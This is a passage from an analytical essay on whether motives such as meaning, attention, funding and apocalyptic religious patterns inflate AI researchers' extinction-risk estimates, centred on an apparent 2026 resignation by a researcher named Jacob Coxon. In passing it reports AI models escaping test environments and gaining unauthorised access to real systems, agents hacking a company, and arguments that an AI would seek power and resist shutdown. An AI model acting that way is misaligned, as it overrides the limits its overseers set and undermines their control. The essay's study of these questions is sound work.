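
The researcher at 30% expects to save about two hundred times as many lives as the researcher at 0.1%. So if people want to matter, and feel that they matter more when they expect to save more lives, someone at 0.1% has a strong motive to raise her estimate. Someone at 30% gains little by moving to 50%, and above 50% the number of lives she expects to save falls. At 99% she expects to save no more than she would at 1%, and at Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% she expects to save about eight. The difference in reward is also smaller than these numbers suggest. The researcher at 0.1% still expects to save 82 people, which would be a good career for a firefighter, and nobody feels two hundred times as heroic as a colleague.

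The assumption about odds describes a danger that researchers gradually reduce, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that governments could prevent this by stopping anyone from building it. Someone with that view can give a very high probability of catastrophe if nothing changes and still think her campaign might save everybody. Her role is larger than that of anyone in the table, but only to the extent that she thinks the campaign might work, and the more likely she thinks it is to succeed, the lower her overall p(doom) should be.

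A person who wants a heroic role therefore has a motive to believe that the danger is high but preventable. This motive could make the default danger look larger than it is, which would raise her p(doom), or make the danger look easier to prevent, which would lower it. It could also make a researcher overrate her own contribution without changing her p(doom). Critics usually mention only the first of these effects.

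Interviews with activists suggest that people lose interest when they can't see an effect. Grzymala-Moszczynska, Coenen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 people in Poland and Norway about climate change and gender equality for *The Whole Thing Is a Juggling Act*. Former activists had typically committed themselves intensely to a cause, then withdrawn when the burdens outweighed the impact they thought they were having. Elad-Strenger, in *Activism as a Heroic Quest for Symbolic Immortality*, traces activism partly to the wish for meaning and for a kind of life after death through one's cause. People who expect extinction can't hope for that kind of life after death, because no one would be left to remember them.

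A hopeless cause can still give a person meaning, though. In *Dying for a Cause*, Kauppinen writes about Sophie Scholl, who distributed leaflets against the Nazis in Munich in 1943 and, after her arrest, refused a chance to save herself by recanting. In the American part of the research on radical leaders, Bernie Sanders's supporters still reported feeling significant after he lost. In significance-quest theory, a person needs to expect to earn respect, and she can sometimes earn it by showing devotion to a cause that fails.

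Yudkowsky offered pessimists a role of this kind in April 2022. He wrote that humanity should aim to die with more dignity, and measured dignity by how much a person raised humanity's log odds of survival. Every researcher in the table does about equally well by that measure, because each improves the odds by about the same proportion. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested a humbler role at the Solstice. He adapted an essay by C. S. Lewis on nuclear war and told the audience to let the AI find them working, teaching, singing and playing with children.

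So a person who puts the risk at 99% can keep a sense of purpose, but neither Yudkowsky's measure nor Miles's advice gives her more purpose than she would have at 50%. A critic who wants to explain the very highest estimates needs to point to some other reward, such as the admiration that one of Arnold's correspondents thought people got for despairing in public.

### Did the meaning come before or after the belief?

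Suppose Ruth works on databases and is happy enough. She reads the arguments about AI risk, tries to refute them, fails, and puts the risk at 20%. She changes jobs because of it, and a year later tells a friend that her work has never meant so much to her. Suppose instead that Ruth has lost her job and her faith, and spends a year looking for something to live for. She hears the same arguments, feels relieved to have found a purpose, and puts the risk at 20% without looking hard for objections. If you interviewed her at work, you might hear the same things in both cases, but only in the second did her wish for meaning help produce the estimate.

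Like that interview, most evidence that AI pessimists find their work meaningful comes from people who already believe the world is at stake. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing what Ruth wanted before she heard the arguments, which objections she looked up, and what other causes were open to her. A person who only wanted a purpose could have worked on malaria, where nobody disputes that people are dying and her relatives wouldn't ask whether she had joined a cult. That counts against the idea that a wish for meaning is enough to explain why people choose AI, though less so for someone who wants to save the whole world, which malaria work doesn't offer.

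Doctors and firefighters find meaning in preventing deaths, and we should expect the same of anyone who can reduce a real danger. Finding meaning in work on AI risk is therefore no sign that the risk is imaginary. But a sense of purpose can affect judgement. A surgeon who loves operating may recommend surgery too often, even though some of her patients need it. A hospital can detect this by comparing her results with those of other surgeons, but nobody can check estimates of extinction risk this way. The example of firefighters shows that people can find meaning in a true belief, but not that a pessimist's estimate is right.

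A researcher's reaction when the danger seems to shrink can still suggest whether her estimate is biased. Most firefighters who arrive at a false alarm are glad to go home. If Ruth reads about a good alignment result and feels loss rather than relief, she has a reason to recheck her 20% estimate.

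## Does public alarm bring attention and status?

A person can feel purpose alone, but attention and status come from other people, so Ruth's audience matters. If a newspaper prints her 30% estimate, most readers will remember that AI might kill everyone, and few will ask where she got the number, which is the first thing other researchers will ask. Researchers respect seriousness, which includes being able to defend the number, and some also respect the boldness to follow an argument to an uncomfortable conclusion.

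A prediction that makes Ruth famous may therefore keep her from being invited to a machine-learning workshop. How bold a prediction seems also depends on what the people around her think. In an office where most people say 30%, she would have to say 95% or 2% to stand out.

The public doesn't obviously pay the most attention to the highest estimate either. Hubinger's "above 10%" made more news than the far higher figures from Hendrycks and Yampolskiy. Reporters cared that Hubinger worked at Anthropic, and an editor can use the headline "could kill us all" for a 10% estimate as easily as for a 90% one. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% might gain a lot of publicity by raising it to 10%, but it's much less clear what she would gain by raising it further to 50%.

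### Bad news and clicks

The news website Upworthy ran thousands of experiments on its readers between January 2013 and April 2015. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, covering about 105,000 headlines shown more than 370 million times in total. Because the headlines in each experiment led to the same story, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

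In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%. This is a small effect. Visitors clicked about 1,390 times per 100,000 headline views, so one more negative word would have added about 32 clicks. Other differences between headlines could matter far more. In one experiment shown in the paper, one headline's click rate was more than four times the other's.

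The researchers had also expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but headlines with more of these words got slightly fewer clicks. Sad words increased clicks slightly, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. Frightening people therefore does not reliably get their attention. But clicking is private, and earlier studies had linked fear and anger to public sharing, which is how posts spread on social media. The headlines also predate ChatGPT by more than seven years.

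*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from the same archive and found that language about group identity added to the effect of negative language. If that holds for AI, a warning may spread further once people start arguing about which party or movement is behind it.

All these clicks went to a website. An editor who makes Ruth's warning sound worse gets more readers without changing Ruth's own estimate. The reward can change her estimate only through something like the escalation Ng described, and experiments on headlines can't show whether that happens.

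### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's warning reached a larger audience than most researchers could hope for. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

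The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported over 115 million views the day after Coxon resigned, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the figure at 169 million by 13 September. A view is one display of a post, so probably fewer people read the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress were soon calling for action.

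Some of Coxon's colleagues also took his side. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and paddo says that colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate". Amodei, who runs the company Coxon had just accused, said he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. They could confirm Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe, but their agreement is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because they had worked in the same place and probably heard many of the same arguments.

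Coxon's full position was milder than the lines that spread. As Stanciuc points out, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake, and said private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. The day after his posts, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future. He also called the word doom "kind of silly". These qualifications are hard to reconcile with his flat statement that neither company was acting responsibly, which almost certainly reached more people. But someone who only wanted a bigger audience would have had little reason to add them.

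It's also doubtful that a high estimate won Coxon his audience. Neither Mills nor the Associated Press quotes any probability from him. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 with a public warning of his own. He was much more senior than Coxon, but paddo calculates that Coxon's thread got 28 times as many views, which would put Leike's at about six million. One likely reason is timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

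### Was it a campaign?

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" and said that people had been laying the groundwork for a long time. His complaint was about how the warning reached the public. He can hardly have meant that Coxon was inventing the danger, since he himself puts the chance of doom at around 20%.

He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who thought the thread was the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. According to Ough, Thayer found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had amplified the posts in the first minutes, when activity has the most effect on the platform's algorithm. He also said that these people shared funders with the AI companies, and that the resignation came conveniently close to the release of a radical AI bill.

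Early support from pessimists is weak evidence of a campaign because it would be likely even without one. A man who fears AI probably has friends and followers who fear it too, and they would be among the first to see his posts and the keenest to share them. To show coordination, Thayer would need something like messages sent before the resignation, or evidence that the same accounts responded much faster to Coxon than they usually do to a warning they like. Even proof of coordination would mainly explain why so many people saw the thread. It wouldn't show that Coxon had exaggerated, since a sincere person with an urgent warning might well ask friends to help spread it.

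Wang (2026) later made a broader version of the charge in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review on 29 October. The article alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for slowing AI down. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Wang says people linked to the movement used Coxon's resignation and a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. He traces the former jobs, donations and financial supporters of the letter's organisers. Those ties show that the organisers knew people in the movement, but they don't show that the signatories didn't mean what they signed. Campaigners can also use a resignation they did nothing to cause.

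### A pessimist before he arrived?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards artificial general intelligence, at first took the resignation more or less at face value. A week later, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had entered the industry with his mind made up and then picked his moment to speak.

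Goertzel notes that in 2021, before working on any leading language model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics is done. He adds that in 2022 Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation close to effective altruism, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". He also points out that 80,000 Hours has advised young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. He thinks Coxon followed that advice and timed his exit for maximum effect.

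We can't infer from any of this what probability Coxon gave in 2021. Someone can attend a college of political technology, or accept money to study the long-term future, and still put the risk at 2%. Coxon also spent the next three years making AI models more capable. That would be odd if he was already convinced they would kill everyone, but less so if he thought he could do some good from inside, or if he grew more worried as the models improved.

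Even if Goertzel is right, the 169 million views can't have caused a belief that Coxon already held five years earlier. This would be a selection effect, in which Coxon chose to work where the danger was because he was already worried. Goertzel also says that Coxon's pessimism "seems heartfelt". A critic could still argue that approval from other effective altruists had raised Coxon's estimate before 2021, but that would need evidence from that period.

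Goertzel's account does weaken the warning in another way, because a warning is better evidence from someone who started the job unworried than from someone already convinced. Many people heard a story in which an ordinary engineer saw something alarming at work and changed his mind. Fortune encouraged this impression with a headline saying he had quit over what he saw in three years at "the lab", when by his own account he had been at Anthropic for four months.

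Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 30% of engineers who arrive unworried would end up warning the public if the companies were heading for catastrophe, and 5% would if they weren't. A warning from one of these engineers should multiply a listener's odds of catastrophe by six. Suppose the figures for engineers who arrive convinced are 90% and 60%. A warning from one of them should multiply the odds by only 1.5. A listener who initially put the probability of catastrophe at 5% would raise it to 24% after a warning from the first engineer, but only to about 7% after a warning from the second. The second engineer may be just as honest and well informed, but he would probably have warned people either way.

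The essay also shows that alarm can lower a researcher's status. Goertzel praises Coxon's technical record, including a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and says he would probably hire him for pretraining work, "well if he wasn't a doomer". Hubinger's respect and Goertzel's reluctance both come from professionals, and a researcher considering speaking out has to guess which reaction she'll meet more often.

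### What the equity shows

Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested and become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills contrasts him with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. The account is Coxon's own, and Mills doesn't give the equity's value. Goertzel says that reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months.

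Giving up equity can be a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Max would each lose $1 million in equity by resigning with a public warning. Ruth thinks the work endangers everyone and would gladly pay that much to leave. Max thinks the danger is nonsense but would enjoy being famous. If fame and a new career are worth $300,000 to him, he stays, and observers can infer that a researcher who resigns is more like Ruth. If they're worth $1.5 million to him, both resign, and observers can't tell from a resignation whether the researcher is sincere.

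The signal depends on what Max expects when he decides. If he has only a one in ten chance of the $1.5 million career, that chance is worth $150,000 to him and he stays. Similarly, Coxon's 169 million views overstate the reward he could have expected. If he had looked up what happened to Leike, he would have expected closer to six million.

Coxon could have waited until November and had both the shares and the audience, so his timing is better evidence of sincerity than the lost money alone. But a wish for attention could still explain the timing. He may have expected a smaller audience by November, since a bill was coming and the summer's incidents were still fresh. Or he may have seen that the sacrifice would itself impress people. It did make news, and Mills wrote that it raised the stakes of the resignation. Giving up money is weaker evidence of sincerity once people know how much others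 admire it.

His remaining OpenAI equity makes his incentives a little less clear. He gains if frightening talk makes AI look powerful and pushes share prices up, but he probably loses if it leads to a ban on superintelligence. Since he was publicly encouraging strict limits, a ban seems closer to what he was trying to bring about.

But giving up the equity is evidence only of Coxon's sincerity. A man who puts his life savings into a friend's restaurant clearly believes in it, but the restaurant may still close within a year. We also learn little about how high Coxon's estimate is, because someone who puts the risk at 5% might refuse to help build AI too. A sacrifice like his is strong evidence against lying, but much weaker evidence against the other three ways Ruth could arrive at 30%. People who have fooled themselves, or whose friends have talked them into a high number, will make real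 sacrifices for it. The equity is slight evidence against motivated reasoning, since it gave Coxon a reason to believe that AI is safe, and he formed or kept the opposite view while he owned it.

### Kokotajlo's example

Daniel Kokotajlo took a different financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. In its exit papers, OpenAI asked him to promise not to criticise the company, and he stood to lose equity he had already earned if he refused. He refused, even though by his own account that equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported on it, so he seems not to have lost the money. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he couldn't have known then that OpenAI would back down.

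Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project and published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape control. Goertzel reports that Coxon told TIME he was inspired by the project and hoped to do work "in that vein", explaining to the public what the next few years will look like. Coxon could therefore see in 2026, as Kokotajlo could not in 2024, that a researcher who leaves an AI company with a warning may have a prominent second career. The same sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity once somebody has shown that it can lead to such a career.

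This doesn't mean Coxon left for the career. Someone who thinks the public is in danger will probably want to keep warning people, just as someone who enjoys the attention will.

### What each side would have predicted

Much of the argument about Coxon relies on facts that both sides should have expected. The table compares how likely each fact was if he meant what he said with how likely it was if he mainly wanted attention.

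| What happened | If he meant it | If he mainly wanted attention |
|---|---|---|
| He left two months before his equity vested | Fairly likely, if he felt he couldn't stay | Less likely, unless he expected the sacrifice to impress people |
| Colleagues confirmed what he said about their beliefs | Likely | Somewhat less likely, since exaggeration would have been tempting |
| He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
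| Pessimists shared his posts in the first minutes | Likely | Likely |
| He hopes to work on warning the public | Likely | Likely |

Thayer relies mainly on the fourth row and Goertzel partly on the fifth, but neither row helps distinguish the two explanations. The first three rows favour sincerity, though not overwhelmingly. It is also easy to make predictions fit once you know what happened, and a hostile reader could fill in the middle column differently.

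Coxon may have been sincere, and rewards may still have raised his estimate. The table leaves out this possibility, which matters most to the argument from motives. To test it, we'd need his estimates from before he joined OpenAI, just before he resigned, and after a year of interviews. If Ng's account is right, the last estimate will be higher than the second even if the evidence hasn't changed.

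## Does funding reward high estimates?

Few AI safety researchers will have Coxon's audience, but nearly all of them need somebody to pay them. Funding determines whether a researcher's job exists and which questions her institute studies. It can therefore matter as much to someone who would happily live on half her salary as to someone who sounds the alarm for cash, the kind of person Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" suggests. MATS, for example, trains people for AI safety research in groups of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Without donors, many of them would probably be doing something else.

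### Who pays, and who decides

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

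The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that as AI work. Tallinn also gives by other routes, and he reports a total of $51 million in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

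Grants of this size can create organisations. Coefficient recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new group that Geoffrey Irving leads. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

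Critics object that the people making these decisions already believe the risk is high. They can choose grantees who agree with them, and the grantees depend on their funding. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators estimate how much good each applicant would do with more money, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. In 2025 the evaluators included Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, and the fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Soares and Bourgon's panel recommended only $46,000 of that, and a different panel recommended the rest. But evaluators discuss applications with one another during the round, so the panels aren't fully separate.

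### The donors' Anthropic shares

Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic. Thayer, who suspected a campaign behind Coxon's resignation, emphasized these investments. According to Ough, the donors respond that they invested to help steer a more responsible company than OpenAI.

Bass (2026), in a post on X that he calls an audit of Anthropic's finances, alleges a feedback loop. He says that when Anthropic's shares rise, Moskovitz's foundation can give more to safety groups and to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. These grantees, he says, then spread alarm, which makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and encourages regulation that suits the company, so the shares rise again. He puts the growth in the foundation's stake at from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. Nobody has confirmed his figures, and even if they are right, they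 don't show that any grantee raised an estimate of AI risk.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. The transfer is a good answer to the charge that the couple talk about danger to get richer, but it doesn't answer Bass, because if the shares now belong to a foundation that pays for safety work, its grantees still depend on the share price.

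But Anthropic's share price gives grantees little reason to raise their p(doom). The most convenient belief for an Anthropic shareholder is that AI is dangerous and Anthropic is the company to trust with it, and a person can believe that whether their estimate is 5% or 30%. Some of the people with the highest estimates, including Yudkowsky and Soares, want a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt the shareholder. Moskovitz himself told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing".

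On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If the shares distort what grantees say, they seem more likely to soften criticism of Anthropic than to raise estimates of the risk.

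The dependence may well grow. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that outside scrutiny of the leading companies increasingly depends on their valuations. For example, Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. Anthropic has now gone public, and its market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day to closer to $1 trillion nine days later, so budgets that rely on those shares are risky.

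### Could they earn more elsewhere?

Someone who mainly wanted money would usually do better at an AI company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* includes a 2024 advertisement for a software engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. That is a lot for charitable work, but AI companies also pay staff in shares. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, an employee who owns one millionth of it has $1 million. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for "higher salaries to compete for top talent", which suggests many of them pay less than their competitors. This reply applies best to engineers like Coxon. A campaigner or policy writer may have no offer from Anthropic, and grant-funded safety work may be the best-paid work she can get.

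AI companies also have far more money than the people who worry about them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is about a hundred times the billion dollars Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 400 times Coefficient's billion, although the leases cover future years and the billion covers one. This gap makes AI safety an odd place to seek riches, but the money there could still do harm, because a researcher whose whole salary comes from one foundation depends on it, however little it spends compared with Anthropic.

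The fear is also older than most of the funding. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Cegłowski was already criticising people who worried about superintelligence in 2016. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round in late 2019 distributed only $2 million. So recent grants can't explain why Yudkowsky became alarmed, but they may help explain why so many more people now work on the problem full-time.

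### How a grant could affect estimates

A grant might change the recipient's mind, or the funder might pick someone who already agreed. Funders might also leave people who disagree without a career.

Suppose Ruth has a two-year grant to test whether AI models deceive their developers. Halfway through, she begins to suspect that the risk of extinction is closer to 2% than 30%. She'll soon have to apply for more money and doesn't want to tell her funder that the project matters less than she thought, so she puts off reconsidering her estimate. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it happens. Funding and alarm have both grown since 2024, but AI models have also become more capable, which could also explain the alarm. The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking cites rapid progress as one reason for now expecting transformative AI sooner.

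Ruth's worry also depends on what she is paid to do. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a $68 million grant over three years, and its benchmarks would be useful to someone who put the risk at 2%. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes warnings such as *AI 2027*. In 2025 it received about $2 million, the largest sum on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. If Kokotajlo decided the danger was negligible, many of his donors would presumably lose interest. So funding is more likely to reward high estimates at organisations that exist to warn people than at those that run experiments.

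The evidence for selection is better. MATS admits only 4–7% of its applicants, and most people who want to train in AI safety presumably think there is a danger to study. The scholarship that Goertzel says Coxon received would also fit this pattern if the foundation chose him because he already shared its concerns.

Funders can also skew the evidence others read. Imagine that they pay for eight projects looking for ways AI could escape control and two looking for reasons it wouldn't, and that each project produces one sound result. A reader who starts with a risk estimate of 1%, doubles her odds for each alarming result and halves them for each reassuring one will end at 39%. If the funders had paid for five of each kind, she would have stayed at 1%. She has treated every result fairly, and she can correct the error only if she knows how the funders chose the projects. The effect is weaker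 if researchers also publish their failures to find dangerous behaviour.

The evidence that funders shut people out is weak. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, accused Open Philanthropy of limiting its grants to protect Moskovitz's reputation. Open Philanthropy disputed this. The complaint is about reputation, so it is little evidence of how the funder treats people with low estimates. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, got $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, so one funder's refusal need not end a career if another funder disagrees.

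Open Philanthropy also recommended $863,143 to Princeton University for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of high risk estimates. But the grant was for a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research, which pessimists want too, and Narayanan was already a professor. A better test would be whether a young researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% could get funding. Such researchers may be rare in AI safety simply because they would rather work on something else.

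### What the worldviews contest rewarded

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was. It received 135 entries and divided $225,000 among six winners (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Most of the winners argued for lower risk or later AI. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing against the claim that human evolution shows how an AI's abilities could suddenly outrun its alignment. David Wheaton won $37,500 for an essay that estimated a less than 1% chance, by default, of "deceptive alignment", in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The judges said that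 they didn't endorse every conclusion, and that they liked some entries for clearly stating an argument they disagreed with.

Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on extinction risk, which it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had already recommended two grants, totalling $6.3 million over three years, for the institute's future research. Those grants are better evidence of openness than the prizes, because they pay people to keep producing forecasts that might show that the funder is wrong.

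The contest and the tournament prize together cost $300,000, about a year's pay for the software engineer in the advertisement. An economist with a university post can write an essay in a few months and go back to her job, but someone who wants to spend ten years arguing that the risk is low needs a salary. The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to read and reward its critics, but much weaker evidence that a critic could make a living from its grants.

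### Disclosure and outside review

To allow for funding's possible influence on an estimate, a listener has to know who funds whom, but the public records are incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts Coefficient's public grants but lacks a total for its non-public ones. Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve evaluators in 2025 stayed anonymous. Anonymity can be useful, since an evaluator may be franker about a friend's application if the friend won't find out.

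Bass wants Congress to investigate. Tallinn has taken the milder step of encouraging applicants to find other donors. Since 2025, his fund has made some grants as promises to match outside donations, partly to make recipients more independent. Nearly $1.4 million of MIRI's $1.6 million was pledged this way. This makes MIRI less dependent on Tallinn, but it will face the same pressure from the other donors if they share his beliefs.

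Medical journals ask authors to declare who funds them. AI safety groups could likewise name their funders in their reports and say whether any of them owns shares in a company being assessed. A funder could ask outsiders with low estimates to score a sample of its rejected applications, to find out whether good proposals fail because of their conclusions. It could also ask every applicant for a p(doom), hide the answer from its grantmakers and ask again two years later. If applicants who narrowly won grants had raised their estimates more than those who narrowly missed out, the money would be a likely cause.

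## How far does the comparison with apocalyptic movements hold?

Some people feared AI before anyone would pay them to, and critics who can't explain this by money often turn to religion. Cegłowski compared these people to strangers in robes, and Andreessen called them a cult. Such critics suspect that pessimists have inherited an old story about the end of the world, along with its excitement and sense of importance, and that this end is no more real than the earlier ones. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had compared AI with apocalyptic faith years before, but he was describing people who looked forward to superintelligence.

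### The optimists came first

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He saw the same pattern in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil, the futurist whom Cegłowski mocked. Both men resented the limits of the human body. They promised that people would copy their minds into machines and live for ever in a virtual paradise, where computers would resurrect the dead by simulating them.

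Moravec and Kurzweil thought this future inevitable, with evolution taking the role that God has in the older stories. Geraci (2010) argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that the public should debate such religious claims openly because they affect how people fund and use robots, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". So he wasn't trying to show that Kurzweil was wrong. He also wasn't describing people who expect extinction. Kurzweil's readers hope that superintelligence comes soon, while Soares wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

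Geraci also looked at Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas make it easier to see a robot as a friend. Some factories had Shinto priests perform rituals when the first industrial robots arrived. A critic could fairly suspect that a Christian background makes Americans quicker to expect an apocalypse. But culture can make people too relaxed as well as too frightened, since a worker who feels at ease with a robot can still be injured by it.

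The closest thing to religious terror among the rationalists is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 Roko, a LessWrong member, suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members saw a resemblance to the God of Sunday school, who punishes sinners. But the usual argument for extinction assumes an AI that lacks the concern for human flourishing Roko imagined, so a reader could fear the basilisk without having any reason to raise her p(doom).

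### One label for builders and pessimists

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, spells out the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look to technology to take humanity beyond its present limits. Rationalists and effective altruists appeared earlier in this report among the pessimists and their funders, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

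Maréchal calls the bundle's believers a cult, but she is mainly attacking billionaires who are building AI, above all Musk. She thinks they want to make other people superfluous and replace democracy with oligarchy. The bundle also includes people who want to stop them. Both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky belong to it. Since members can hold almost any p(doom), membership doesn't explain why someone's is high.

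The religious comparison fits Andreessen too. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) points out the "creedal note" in a manifesto he wrote, which contains the sentence "We believe in evolution" twice.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticises both optimists and pessimists. He repeats a joke that calls the singularity, the point at which technological progress is supposed to escape human control, "the rapture of the geeks". But readers can judge his best objection to Bostrom, and the pessimists' reply, without considering religion. Grba sees no reason why software designed to pursue a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and make that its ultimate purpose. Pessimists reply that an AI would seek power as a means to whatever goal it already had, for the same reason that it would resist a shutdown. Grba also finds it plausible that engineers will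 hand critical tasks to AI systems they can't adequately control, which is part of what the pessimists fear.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies the comparison most directly to pessimists, using a six-stage template. The world is in a bad state, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials begins, humanity comes close to destruction, something intervenes to save it, and utopia follows. In the AI version, the prophecy is that technology will free us from our mortal bodies, and the utopia is an endless digital life. The prophecy and the utopia are Kurzweil's hopes, and the dangers in the middle stages are Yudkowsky's fears. The template is complete only when the two camps' views are combined, and many pessimists would accept only the dangerous stages.

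The template is also loose enough to fit true stories. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If a real asteroid were coming, astronomers would warn us, people would panic, everyone would be in danger, and a rescue would succeed or fail. Thelot concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". By the same reasoning, a government should ignore astronomers who warn of a real asteroid.

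### A prophet, a chosen few and a final enemy

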